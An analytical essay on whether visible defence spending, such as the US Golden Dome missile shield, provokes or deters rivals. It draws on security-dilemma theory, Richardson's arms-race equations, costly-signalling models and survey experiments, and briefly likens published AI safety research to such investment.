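# How rivals respond to visible defence spending and published safety research: provocation or deterrence

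## What counts as visible defensive investment, and how a rival can respond

When a state or company openly spends on its own protection, its rivals may back down, speed up, or carry on as planned. Golden Dome, the American missile shield, is a current case. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 and presented a plan that May, with an estimated cost of $175 billion and a focus on interceptors in orbit, according to TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation*. The stated aim of the order, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, is to deter and defend against any air attack on the United States. It names "peer" adversaries, a term that includes Russia and China, as well as rogue states.

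The day after the announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the plan had "clear offensive implications" and warned of an arms race. Russia was calmer at first. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the shield a "sovereign matter" for the United States and pointed out that nobody had seen any details. But by early 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was calling the project "highly provocative", as Fox News reported in *Russia reportedly slams Trump's Golden Dome as 'provocative'*. Later that year Russia and China issued a joint declaration that treated the shield as an obvious threat to strategic stability (roughly, the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Reuters, carried the text in *Русия и Китай критикуват САЩ заради "Златния купол" на Тръмп*.

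Besides complaining, planners in Moscow or Beijing must decide how to respond to the shield. They can ask for more missiles so that some get through, ask for missiles that fly low or manoeuvre, or wait to see whether the shield works. The Congressional Budget Office, as 24 Chasa summarises its report, put the cost of such a system at $1.2 trillion over twenty years and concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm it. Planners must also guess what the shield is for. The 2025 order named peer rivals, while the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) gives a narrower aim in its title ("decapitation" means a strike meant to kill a country's leaders).

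### Budgets, weapons and papers

Visible defensive investment means spending, weapons or research that the owner intends for protection and that rivals know about. Because the definition depends on the owner's intention, which rivals can't see, Golden Dome counts as defensive even though China reads it as preparation for attack. A secret bunker may save lives in a war, but it doesn't count because it can't influence a rival who doesn't know about it.

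Rivals can see such investment in different forms. One is the defence budget, which is a rather poor measure of capability. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that expenditure is an input and not a capability, that countries differ in how much capability they get for their money, and that comparisons can shift with the exchange rate the analyst picks. Rivals can learn more from a deployed weapon, because they can photograph it, count it and estimate its range, but many weapons serve for attack as well as defence.

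Published research differs from other visible defensive investments, such as interceptors, because a rival can use it just by reading it. This matters most for artificial intelligence, where companies publish safety research, which is work to make AI systems behave as intended or to find out how dangerous they are. Suppose a company describes a training method that makes its model follow instructions more reliably. A competitor learns that the company cares about reliability, and it also gets the method.

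### Not attacking and not competing

People use "deterrence" to mean either that a rival does not attack or that it does not try to keep up, and either can happen without the other. Here, *deterrence* means only that a rival refrains from attack because attack now looks too costly or unlikely to succeed. *Dissuasion* means that a rival slows or abandons its own build-up because competing no longer looks worthwhile. *Provocation*, the opposite of dissuasion, means that a rival arms more or faster than it would have without the investment.

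A missile shield can deter a rival from attacking and also provoke it to build more weapons. In a hypothetical case, a rival has 100 missiles and a new shield stops 40 percent of those it fires. A full attack would now land 60 missiles instead of 100, so a rival that was tempted to attack has less reason to. But a rival that kept its missiles only to deter attacks on itself now needs 167 to land 100. It builds 67 more, even though it is no more likely to start a war than before.

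Some of the disagreement over Golden Dome comes from confusing how well a defence helps a country survive attacks with how it affects competition between rivals. The Atlantic Council bases its argument on the lives that missile defences saved in the Middle East. Brookings, in *The right dome for America* (2026), warns that the shield could cause an arms race, and also doubts that the protection would be real. The shield could provide some useful protection and still cause an arms race.

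The reverse, dissuasion without deterrence, is also possible and more dangerous. A rival that decides it can't keep up may stop building and attack before the shield is finished, while it still has a chance. Armed attack is hardly an issue between AI companies, where the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the rival competes harder.

### The security dilemma, and two models of the rival

The classic explanation for why a state would arm against a rival's defences is the security dilemma, in which steps that make one side safer make the other less safe. The political scientist John Herz, who named it, argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that groups with no authority above them seek power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and forces them to prepare for the worst. This cycle can happen even if nobody wants a war. The British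 historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same idea at about the same time and called it "Hobbesian fear". According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming it, and Herz disagreed. Scholars still disagree about how constant the dilemma is. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in it and almost always compete, while others think it eases when defence is easier than attack.

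Robert Jervis, another political scientist, described two opposing models of a rival in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) compares them. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened. One side applies pressure to improve the rival's behaviour, but the rival becomes alarmed or angry and acts more aggressively. The first side concludes that it was too soft and presses harder. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious. It learns from concessions that threats work, so it makes more demands, and when the other side finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far. The remedy is conciliation in the spiral model and firmness in the deterrence model, and each is harmful if the rival is of the other type. According to the handout, firmness is safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it. Some aggressors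 sincerely believe they are victims, and even justified firmness may backfire with them.

Neither model fits a shield exactly, because Jervis was writing about threats and concessions, and a shield is neither, at least on its face. The spiral model applies to the extent that the rival sees the shield as a threat, and the deterrence model to the extent that it would have seen the lack of one as weakness. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, warns against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory in general, which mostly makes no assumptions about what the rival wants. The model assumes that the rival is highly expansionist and knows the defender is not, that the two have few interests in common, and that weakness over one issue destroys credibility over others. Glaser's larger objection is that both models leave out rivals who are greedy and insecure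 at once. A shield might stop such a rival from attacking but also frighten it into building weapons, which is the mixed result in the missile example above.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist better known for his work on the weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms-race model has two of them, one for each country:

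$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here *x* is the level of arms of country A, *y* that of country B, and *t* is time, so the left-hand sides are the rates at which each country is adding arms. The terms on the right are three pressures:

- *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called them defence coefficients and took them to be positive.
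- *a* and *b* measure fatigue and expense: the more a country already has, the harder it finds it to go on adding.
- *g* and *h* stand for grievance. They are positive when a country is dissatisfied and negative when it is content.

The two countries settle down to steady levels when

$$ab > kl$$

that is, when fatigue outweighs mutual reaction. If *kl* is larger, any push away from the balance point grows, and arms can run away upwards. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, draws attention to an uncomfortable case. Let *g* and *h* both be negative, so that both countries are content and neither has any aggressive intent. If *kl* exceeds *ab*, they can still end up in an arms race, once their arms have risen past the balance point. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggression is really defensiveness of this kind.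 It is the security dilemma again, in algebra.

The equations have more letters in them than the question needs. Suppose A holds its arms at some level and B has finished adjusting. Then *dy/dt* is zero, and the second equation rearranges to

$$y = \frac{l}{b}\,x + \frac{h}{b}$$

The slope, *l/b*, is B's *reaction coefficient*, the amount B's arms change for each unit A adds, once B has fully adjusted. (A's own is *k/a*.) If arms are measured as annual spending and A raises its budget from 100 to 110, B adds 5 with a coefficient of +0.5, changes nothing with a coefficient of zero, and cuts 3 with a coefficient of −0.3. A positive coefficient means provocation, a negative one dissuasion, and zero indifference. Richardson's own version assumes that *k* and *l* are positive, which rules out dissuasion, so a test for dissuasion has to drop that assumption.

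The stability condition also becomes easier to read. Dividing it by *ab* gives

$$\frac{k}{a}\cdot\frac{l}{b} < 1$$

so the product of the two reaction coefficients must be below one. If both are +0.5, A's extra 10 leads B to add 5, A answers with 2.5, B with 1.25, and the process dies out with A about 13.3 higher and B about 6.7 higher. If both are +1.2, each round is larger than the last. A positive coefficient, then, doesn't by itself mean an endless race. It may only mean that some of what A hoped to gain leaks away.

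A single coefficient can't capture every response. If B kept its total budget the same but moved money from bombers to decoys, its coefficient would be zero even though it had clearly responded. Smith mentions the old contest between castle builders and the makers of siege trains, in which the two sides built different kinds of things. The coefficient also doesn't measure whether B attacks.

### The missing comparison

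Calculating a reaction coefficient requires knowing what the rival would have spent otherwise, which no one can observe. Suppose A's budget rises from 100 to 110, as before, and B's then rises from 80 to 88. A's increase provoked B only if B would otherwise have spent less than 88. If B would have spent 83, A's increase added 5 and the coefficient is +0.5. If B would have spent 88 anyway, the coefficient is zero. If B would have spent 91, A's increase made B spend 3 less, and the coefficient is −0.3 even though B's budget grew.

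Richardson's own data have this problem. He tested his equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913, when the total for all four rose from £199 million to £289 million. For simplicity, he gave both alliances the same coefficients. The yearly increase in the total rose almost linearly with the total, with a slope of about 0.73 per year, which in his model means an unstable race. He called the fit "marvelously good", but it rests on four points, and the combined total doesn't show which side was responding to the other.

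Separating them again doesn't help much. In the figures that Florida State University reproduces, France and Russia together added £12.5 million from 1909 to 1911, while Germany and Austria-Hungary added £3.2 million, a ratio of about 0.26. From 1911 to 1913 the increases were £38.9 million and £35.2 million, a ratio of about 0.9. Germany and Austria-Hungary may have reacted late, or they may have hardly reacted at all and then launched their own programme, to which France and Russia responded. Smith calls this an identification problem, meaning that quite different explanations predict the same data. Budgets can grow exponentially because two countries are reacting to each other, because each has an arms industry pushing for more spending, or because both are worried about a third country.

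Delay makes this problem worse. If B closes the gap to its new level at a continuous rate of 0.4 per year, only about 1.6 of the 5 it will eventually add in the example above appears after one year. B may also have expected A's increase and reacted before it happened.

Golden Dome will present the same difficulty. China had already greatly expanded its missile force before 2025, so missiles it builds after the announcement are not necessarily a response to it. Statements by Chinese officials won't settle the matter, because a government that planned to build anyway would still have good reason to blame Golden Dome. Claims of deterrence face a similar problem, since a rival that stays quiet may never have intended to attack.

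Three positions have survived because the crucial comparison is missing. The first is that visible strength deters ambitious rivals from attacking and leads some to give up competing as well. The second is that visible defence provokes rivals, who can't be sure that it is only defence and so arm against the worst case. The third is that rivals mostly follow their own plans, driven by domestic politics, money and technology, so the reaction coefficient is close to zero.

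## The case that visible strength deters

People who think visible strength deters assume that governments attack when they expect to gain by it. They conclude that a country can mostly expect peace if it shows its rivals that they would not gain by attacking. Many also expect dissuasion, in which rivals who can't catch up stop trying, but the argument about attack is much better developed.

### Punishment and denial

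The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) distinguishes fending off an attack from making a rival afraid to try one. Fending off an attack depends on relative strength, and opposing strengths can cancel out. Two countries may still be able to hurt each other terribly even if neither can defeat the other, and the fear this creates depends on what each one values. Schelling's example was the American threat to destroy Soviet society in reply to a surprise attack. A hundred million deaths would not stop an attack already under way, so the threat is useful only if it prevents one.

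Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, summarises the political scientist Glenn Snyder's distinction between two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens a rival with unacceptable harm after an attack, while deterrence by denial convinces it that an attack won't succeed without losses far greater than it would accept. Missile shields and border forts work mainly by denial. Some weapons do a bit of both. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, for example, wanted a German battle fleet that could cripple the stronger Royal Navy even while losing to it.

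A simple attack decision shows how the two work. The rival's expected gain from attacking is

$$G = pV - c$$

where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* the value of the prize and *c* the cost of the war to the rival. Staying at peace counts as zero. With a prize worth 100, a 50% chance of winning and a war cost of 30, the expected gain is 20, and the rival attacks. Now suppose the defender builds visible defences that cut the chance to 35% and raise the cost to 40. The gain becomes a loss of 5, and the rival stays at home. Neither change would have been enough alone. With only the worse odds the rival would still expect to gain 5, and with only the higher cost it would expect to gain 10.

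The defender could get the same −5 through punishment, by leaving the rival's odds and original losses unchanged and threatening retaliation that would take another 25 from it. The threat works only if the rival puts the chance of retaliation above 80%. At 60%, the rival expects to lose 15 to retaliation and still comes out 5 ahead. Denial depends less on such guesses, because a country under attack will almost certainly use its defences.

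Neither method works in secret. A rival that doesn't know about the new defences still calculates a gain of 20. It attacks, discovers that its chances were 35%, and probably loses a war it would not have started had it known. Schelling adds that the rival must know which actions will bring harm and believe that it can avoid the harm by not taking them. A speaker in War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, an Army War College discussion of Schelling, contrasts this with standing at the back with a big club and hoping the enemy gets the message.

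### Why rivals believe spending

The rival has to estimate the defender's strength and will to fight, and the defender has a strong incentive to exaggerate both. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that capability isn't enough. A state that wants to persuade others it would fight abroad must communicate its intentions, and it may have to acquire them deliberately. Words don't help much, because a state that would never fight can say the same things as one that would.

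*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of signal that a bluffer would find harder to copy. A leader can sink costs by spending money that is gone whatever happens next. Suppose one state values an island at 100 and another values a similar island at 10. If a convincing show of force costs 20, only the first state will pay for it. Leaders can also tie their hands by doing something that hurts them only if a rival issues a challenge and they back down. The usual example is a public promise to defend an ally, since voters may punish a leader who breaks it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

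Some experimental evidence supports the view that visible strength deters. In a survey experiment with members of the Israeli Knesset, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how politicians judged another side's resolve. In separate experiments, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) found that low-cost signals of either kind were no more credible than free ones, while high-cost signals were much more credible. A token defence programme may therefore add no credibility.

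Quek also distinguishes costs a state has already paid from those it has only committed to paying, which he calls installment costs. A rival has to guess whether the state will keep paying them. By this reasoning, announcing a $175 billion missile shield is a weaker signal than having spent the $175 billion. Even a credible signal of resolve doesn't show what the state is resolved to do, so it may also frighten a rival that had no plans to attack.

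### Arms that change the odds

Fearon's pure sunk cost leaves the military balance unchanged, but real arms shift it. Slantchev (2005) models this in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. A defender holding some territory decides how much to spend on arms. A challenger sees the amount and either gives up or arms in turn. If the challenger arms, the defender can concede or resist, and if it resists, the challenger must attack or back down. Neither side can recover what it spends on arms, but the spending improves its chances in a war.

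In one of Slantchev's examples, with the numbers multiplied by 100, the territory is worth 60 to the defender and 50 to the challenger. Fighting would cost the defender 20 and the challenger 1, on top of what each spends on arms. If the defender knows all this, it spends 37. Before spending, it would have conceded rather than fought, because even its best possible war would have left it 2 worse off. After spending, it would lose 37 by conceding but only about 5 by fighting, so it will fight. The challenger can see this and gives up. Spending has given the defender an intention to fight that it didn't have before, much as Schelling suggested, and it keeps territory worth 60 after spending 37.

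Deterrence is less reliable when the defender doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory. Suppose the defender knows only that the value lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. It then does best to spend 25. A challenger who values the territory below 36 gives up, and one who values it above 55 arms so heavily that the defender concedes. Anyone in between fights, so the chance of war is 19%. The challenger from the earlier example, who values the territory at 50, now goes to war because the defender's 25 is too little to deter her but enough to make forcing a concession more expensive than fighting.

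In the model, a defender who spends enough on arms deters every possible challenger. But by Slantchev's formulas, doing so in this example would cost about 80, which is more than the territory is worth to the defender.

### When arms keep the peace

In Slantchev's model, the defender arms first. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) instead has two countries choose their arms at the same time, observe each other's forces, and then decide whether to fight. If neither attacks, they choose arms again in the next period.

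The outcome depends mostly on the cost of war. Suppose each country produces 100 per period and values next period's output half as much as this period's. The winner of a war would capture half of the loser's future output, and each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their arms. If war costs each country more than 50, both can stay unarmed, because even a certain victory wouldn't be worth the cost. If it costs less than 12.5, they may arm equally and fight at once to avoid the expense of staying armed. Between those figures, war comes eventually, although peace can last a long time first. Permanent peace is fragile in this range because two well-armed countries that feel safe can each save money by cutting their arms a little, and when arms are low, either can gain by re-arming and attacking.

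Jackson and Morelli prove that in this middle range there must be three sorts of country, or one country that varies its behaviour between them. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked. Hawks arm heavily and sometimes attack. Deterrents arm at a moderate level, which protects them from at least some hawks but isn't worth the cost as a means of attacking doves. Without deterrents the mixture could not last, because every country would do better as a hawk than as a dove.

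In a version of the model with three levels of arms, there are fewer wars when arms become more decisive, meaning that a hawk is more likely to beat a dove. Being a dove becomes more dangerous and being a hawk more tempting, and the balance between them holds only if more countries choose the deterrent level. This supports the view that strength keeps the peace, though countries may spend more on arms and so be no better off overall. The level that keeps the peace is one that protects a country without making it attractive for that country to attack, so the model doesn't support having as many arms as possible.

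### Giving up the race

The case for dissuasion is clearest in the economics of patent races. Suppose a patent worth 100 goes to the first company to finish ten stages of research, each costing 6. A company working alone would spend 60 and earn 40. Now suppose a second company works at the same speed but is one stage behind. If both continue, the second company pays for all its remaining stages and gets nothing. It can't hope to outlast the leader, because the leader has less left to spend, so it drops out.

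Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in 1983 that, under some conditions, an arbitrarily small head start can produce this result. For this to happen, the laggard must see that it is behind, and the leader must be able to see any attempt to catch up and respond in time. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1985 that a company with more stages left may still be the effective leader if it values the prize more or can do the research more cheaply.

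The result fails when the laggard can leapfrog, that is, overtake the leader before the leader can react, for example by working in secret or having a lucky breakthrough. If a radical design costs 15 and has a 20% chance of winning the patent, its expected value is 20 and the laggard should try it. At 10%, it should give up. So a small lead no longer discourages the laggard when leapfrogging is possible, although a large one still may. A laggard may also stay in with no hope of winning if second place is worth something.

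A more basic difference between arms races and patent races is that a state that drops out of an arms race may be conquered. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models states that add weapons one unit at a time and can attack at any time. If an attacker needs 1.5 times its rival's arms to win, a state with five units can't yet beat one with four, but it could after adding one more if the laggard didn't respond. Provided that weapons are cheap or the states are patient, the laggard almost certainly builds and the leader almost certainly doesn't, which is the opposite of what happens in the patent race. Two evenly matched states may both build until a single unanswered addition would no longer allow a successful attack, and then stop. In this example, that point is three units each.

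Fearon finds something like dissuasion when a greedy state faces one with no interest in conquest. The greedy state wants weapons only for what it can win with them, so it has no reason to build a large army it won't be able to use. In some cases the peaceful state arms, the greedy one does not, and there is no war. But neither side can be sure what the other will do, and in other cases the greedy state arms alone and attacks, or both build up to a stable level.

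### The rival's fears, and the cost of guessing wrong

Visible strength deters best when a rival wants gains and doesn't fear attack. In the attack decision above, an expected loss of 5 from attacking was enough to deter the rival because peace was worth zero. But if a frightened rival thinks that waiting will bring an attack on itself and an expected loss of 20, striking first is the better choice, and the same defences fail to deter it. If it mistakes those defences for preparations to attack, they also make waiting look worse. An overconfident rival that puts its chances of winning at 50% when they are really 35% will also attack, because it expects to gain 10 even with the higher war cost.

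Those who favour strength reply that nobody can be sure of a rival's motives, and that weakness is the worse mistake. A country can later slow an arms race that it started needlessly, but it may not recover from a conquest. Suppose that being weak against an aggressor does 500 units of harm, that arming against a rival who is only frightened does 50 units of harm through wasted spending, and that arming reliably stops an aggressor. Then arming is the better choice if the chance that the rival is an aggressor is above one in eleven. Few governments would trust a serious rival enough to put the chance lower than that.

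The reply is strong where survival is at stake but weaker for smaller stakes. In another of Slantchev's examples, where war is much more expensive for the challenger, the defender does best to spend only 7 on territory it values at 60 and accept a 67% chance of having to give it up. Full protection would cost more than the likely concession.

The calculation also assumes that arming against a frightened rival only wastes money. If doing so also adds a 10% chance of a war costing 500, its expected cost doubles to 100, and arming is worthwhile only if the chance of facing an aggressor is above one in six. If it adds a 50% chance of war, the chance of facing an aggressor must be above three in eight.

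## The case that visible defence provokes

A government that arms for its own protection usually knows that it means no harm, but its rivals don't. In a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, W. G. Nicholson reckoned that Britain would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" if it built a line to Seistan and Russia did nothing. He thought Russia would gain a "considerable offensive advantage" if it built one and Britain did nothing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the passage and notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

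Few military measures protect one country without threatening others. A householder can bar the windows or move to a safer street and worry only burglars, but a navy strong enough to protect one country's trade can also cut off another's, whatever its government intends. Even a rival that trusts the present government has to consider that the next one may have different intentions, since no government can bind its successors.

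### When the dilemma is worst

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether defensive arms look different from offensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own.

The balance between attack and defence affects arms races and war differently. An arms race depends on what it costs to offset a rival's spending. If 50 cents of defence cancels a dollar of attacking forces, a country whose rival adds $10 of those forces can restore its safety by adding $5 of defence, and the race dies out. If it takes $1.20, the race escalates. War depends more on whether striking first gives an advantage. If it does, a frightened country has reason to attack at once in a crisis, even if it wants nothing from its rival.

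The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Peaceful countries then buy the same weapons as aggressors and may have to strike first to be safe. Jervis knew of no perfect case but thought Europe before the First World War came close. Bismarck's quick, easy victories had persuaded governments that attackers win, so they recruited allies in advance, raised their military budgets sharply when others did, and hurried to mobilise once war seemed likely.

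The security dilemma is milder when offensive and defensive arms look alike but defence has the advantage, as Jervis thought was true for most of history. Fortresses favoured the defender, but they usually came with armies and mobile guns that could support an attack. Rivals couldn't tell a country's intentions from the kind of weapons it bought, though they could learn something from the quantity. Quantity can mislead too, because a country that arms heavily may just be frightened. Confronting a frightened country will make it arm more, while conciliating it will make it arm less.

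Offensive and defensive arms can also be easy to tell apart when attack has the advantage. Jervis imagines two nuclear powers that keep their missiles on submarines and have both become very good at hunting submarines. Since missile submarines are poor at hunting each other, a peaceful power can show its intentions by not buying the hunting equipment, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy it. But a country that knows it would never attack may regard its own submarine-hunting programme as harmless insurance, and assume that its rival sees the programme the same way.

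The safest combination is a strong defence that nobody can mistake for attack. Missile submarines that no one can find come close, since neither side's fleet threatens the other's, so neither side has to match the other. Jervis's other example is again Europe before 1914, where trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Germany and France could each have fortified their frontiers without endangering the other, but their leaders believed that attack had the advantage and acted accordingly.

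The argument that visible defence provokes rivals is strong for anything that could help an attack, which on Jervis's account includes protecting cities from nuclear missiles, and weak for a fortress that can't move. It also depends on how much the rival could lose by waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could risk waiting for an aggressor to reveal himself before responding, but Austria could not because it was surrounded by strong powers.

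### Fear without bias

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in 1997 that a spiral can happen without misjudgement. The states in his model draw the best conclusions they can from what they see, and a build-up still makes them more afraid. Many other accounts blame bias, saying that leaders think their own peaceful aims are obvious and see malice in other states' weapons.

The reasoning uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *q* be the rival's initial estimate of the chance that the builder is aggressive, *a* the chance that an aggressive state builds, and *p* the chance that a peaceful state builds. After seeing a build-up, the rival's estimate becomes

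$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)p}$$

Suppose the rival starts at 20% and thinks that aggressive states build 90% of the time and peaceful ones 45% of the time. Out of 100 such states, 20 are aggressive and 18 of those build. Of the 80 peaceful states, 36 build. That makes 54 builders, of which 18 are aggressive, so the estimate rises to 33%. The result depends heavily on how often peaceful states build:

| Peaceful states build | Estimate after a build-up | Estimate after restraint |
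|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 20% | 20% |
| 45% of the time | 33% | 4% |
| 10% of the time | 69% | 3% |

A rival therefore learns little from routine defence spending, which peaceful and aggressive states both do, but a lot from unusual spending. In one of the previous section's examples, arming was worthwhile only if the chance of facing an aggressor was above three in eight (37.5%). A rival with that threshold would ignore a build-up that raised its estimate to 33% and respond to one that raised it to 69%.

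This may explain some disputes in which both sides seem sincere. Suppose American officials think that almost any country able to build a missile shield would do so, while Chinese planners think that a peaceful country would rarely build one. The Americans will expect China's estimate of the chance that the United States is hostile to stay at 20%, but the Chinese will raise it to 69%. Both sides are reasoning correctly from different assumptions about how often peaceful countries build shields, and nobody has good figures for that.

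Restraint can reassure for the same reason. If peaceful states build 45% of the time, a rival that sees a state hold back lowers its estimate that the state is aggressive from 20% to 4%. Kydd found that weak states, and states that arms races and wars would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to hold back to show that they are peaceful. But aggressive states can also hold back, to lull their rivals. If they did so half the time, and peaceful states did so 90% of the time, restraint would lower the estimate only to 12%.

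Some build-ups should make a rival less afraid. Suppose peaceful states build frontier forts 90% of the time, while aggressive states, which have less use for them, build them 45% of the time. A rival that sees forts going up should lower its estimate of the chance that the builder is aggressive from 20% to 11%. Visible defence frightens a rival only if the rival thinks an aggressor would be more likely than a peaceful state to build it, so Jervis's question of whether offensive and defensive arms look alike matters a great deal.

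### How small doubts spread

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in 2004 that even a small doubt about a rival can lead both countries to arm. In their model, two countries decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. Each very likely prefers that neither side arm, but would rather arm than face an armed rival without weapons. There is a small chance, though, that a country will arm whatever the other does.

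Suppose a country loses 100 if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 5 if it is the only one armed. Each country knows its own cost of arming, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. A country with a cost below 5 arms in any case, so each country faces at least a 6% chance that its rival will arm. That risk makes arming worthwhile at any cost below about 11, which raises the chance to 14%. A 14% risk makes arming worthwhile at costs up to 18. Repeating this step raises the chance to 22%, 33%, 45%, 60%, 78% and 98%, until every country arms. Yet in 88% of possible pairs, the outcome both countries most preferred was for neither to arm.

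The process stops early if arming is expensive enough. With costs spread between 0 and 200 instead, the chance that a country arms settles just below 5%. Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking first can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if countries that always arm are rare enough, even though neither side has to keep its word.

This model shows how a modest rise in suspicion could have a large effect. If an unusual defence programme convinces a rival that the builder is slightly more likely to arm whatever the rival does, the rival may arm, and the builder, expecting this, has more reason to arm further. The model doesn't show a rival responding to a visible build-up, because neither country sees the other's weapons before choosing.

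### Politics inside the rival country

The argument so far treats each country as a single decision-maker. Glaser argues that a build-up can also change a rival's policy by shifting power between groups inside the rival country. It gives officials who already wanted more missiles a stronger argument against those who opposed them. If 48 of the rival's 100 legislators already favour a larger missile force, the build-up needs to change only three more votes to produce a majority.

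The people making the argument also have reason to exaggerate. Glaser cites the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, who reported that American supporters of missiles with several independently aimed warheads overstated Soviet progress on such missiles. Restraint can strengthen the other side of the debate. Matthew Evangelista, whom Glaser also cites, argued that West Europeans who favoured purely defensive forces influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's policy on conventional arms through their contacts with civilian reformers in Moscow.

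Glaser separates offensive forces that a country needs for its security from those it doesn't need, and expects rivals to see more malice in the unneeded ones. Rivals may still be wrong, since a country might build unneeded weapons to trade away in arms talks or for domestic political reasons.

A frightened rival can also become more likely to fight. Glaser notes that insecure states are less willing to compromise, use more confrontational tactics in crises and have more reason to start a preventive war.

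### What experiments have found

The best-documented experiments test responses to attacks rather than build-ups. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, use "provocation" to mean that threats or violence make the target more willing to fight. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans online to read about a tense dispute with China over military access to the East China Sea. Of those who read only the background, 40% supported using force to assert American claims, compared with 64% of those who also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war was 42% in the first group and 58% in the second.

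An attack also reveals something about the attacker's aims, so the researchers wrote two further scenarios whose outcomes differed only by chance. In both, a Chinese plane makes several dangerous passes at an American one. It narrowly misses in one version and collides in the other, killing the American pilot. Respondents judged China's intentions about the same in both versions, but 58% supported force after the collision and 46% after the near miss. Another scenario, in which the pilot died in a storm, had no detectable effect. Dafoe and colleagues think harm from a rival puts a country's honour and reputation at stake, although they call their evidence for this suggestive.

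These results don't carry over directly to defence spending, because building a missile shield doesn't kill anyone. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran an experiment closer to the security dilemma, surveying people in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in the public, especially among Chinese respondents. They also tested the common advice to consider the other side's point of view. Doing so changed which policies people preferred, but often made them favour escalation. One possible reason is that someone who imagines the rival's position may conclude that the rival is frightened and about to arm.

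Surveys of the public can't show directly what a government would do. But Kertzer compared how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to 162 experimental treatments, and concludes that political scientists exaggerate the gap between them. Committees may still behave differently from individuals. In an experiment by Kertzer and three colleagues, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when given new information. If governments behave like those groups, both a rival's build-up and its restraint may change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule implies.

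Strength also makes it harder for a state to reassure its rivals. Schelling argued that deterrence requires a rival to believe it can avoid harm by behaving itself. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, and powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint. A nationally representative survey experiment, in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China, supports this argument. Strength does not necessarily calm the country that has it, either. *The Damocles Delusion* presents experiments from the United States and China which support the idea that a sense of power makes people see more threats.

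Provocation and deterrence can work together. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) models a challenger whose signals of resolve make its target more determined to resist. In the model, this side effect can make the signals more credible, presumably because a bluffer has more to fear from a determined opponent.

### Telling fear from excuses

Sceptics reply that governments that complain of provocation are often making excuses for what they already wanted to do. Dafoe and colleagues recount, for example, that in 1788 the Swedish king staged a fake Russian attack on the town of Puumala, and the Swedish parliament agreed to support a war with Russia. Whether a rival is frightened or making excuses matters for policy, because firmness is a better response to a greedy state than to a frightened one. Glaser applies this point to China and Russia in *Fear Factor* (2024).

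A shield provokes a rival if the rival arms more than it otherwise would have, even if its complaints about the shield are insincere. If a general who has always wanted more missiles gets them by citing a foreign shield to the legislature, the shield has provoked a build-up, even if the general never feared it. Making an excuse can also commit a leader to act on it. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke foreign provocations, real or exaggerated, face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Their evidence comes from two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China.

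Dated plans would help show whether a missile shield caused a rival to buy missiles. If the rival's generals requested them and its government agreed to pay before either had any hint of the shield, the shield didn't cause the purchase. The choice of weapons is also evidence. A government worried about a shield should buy things that get past it, such as decoys or low-flying missiles. If it buys landing craft instead, the shield is probably an excuse.

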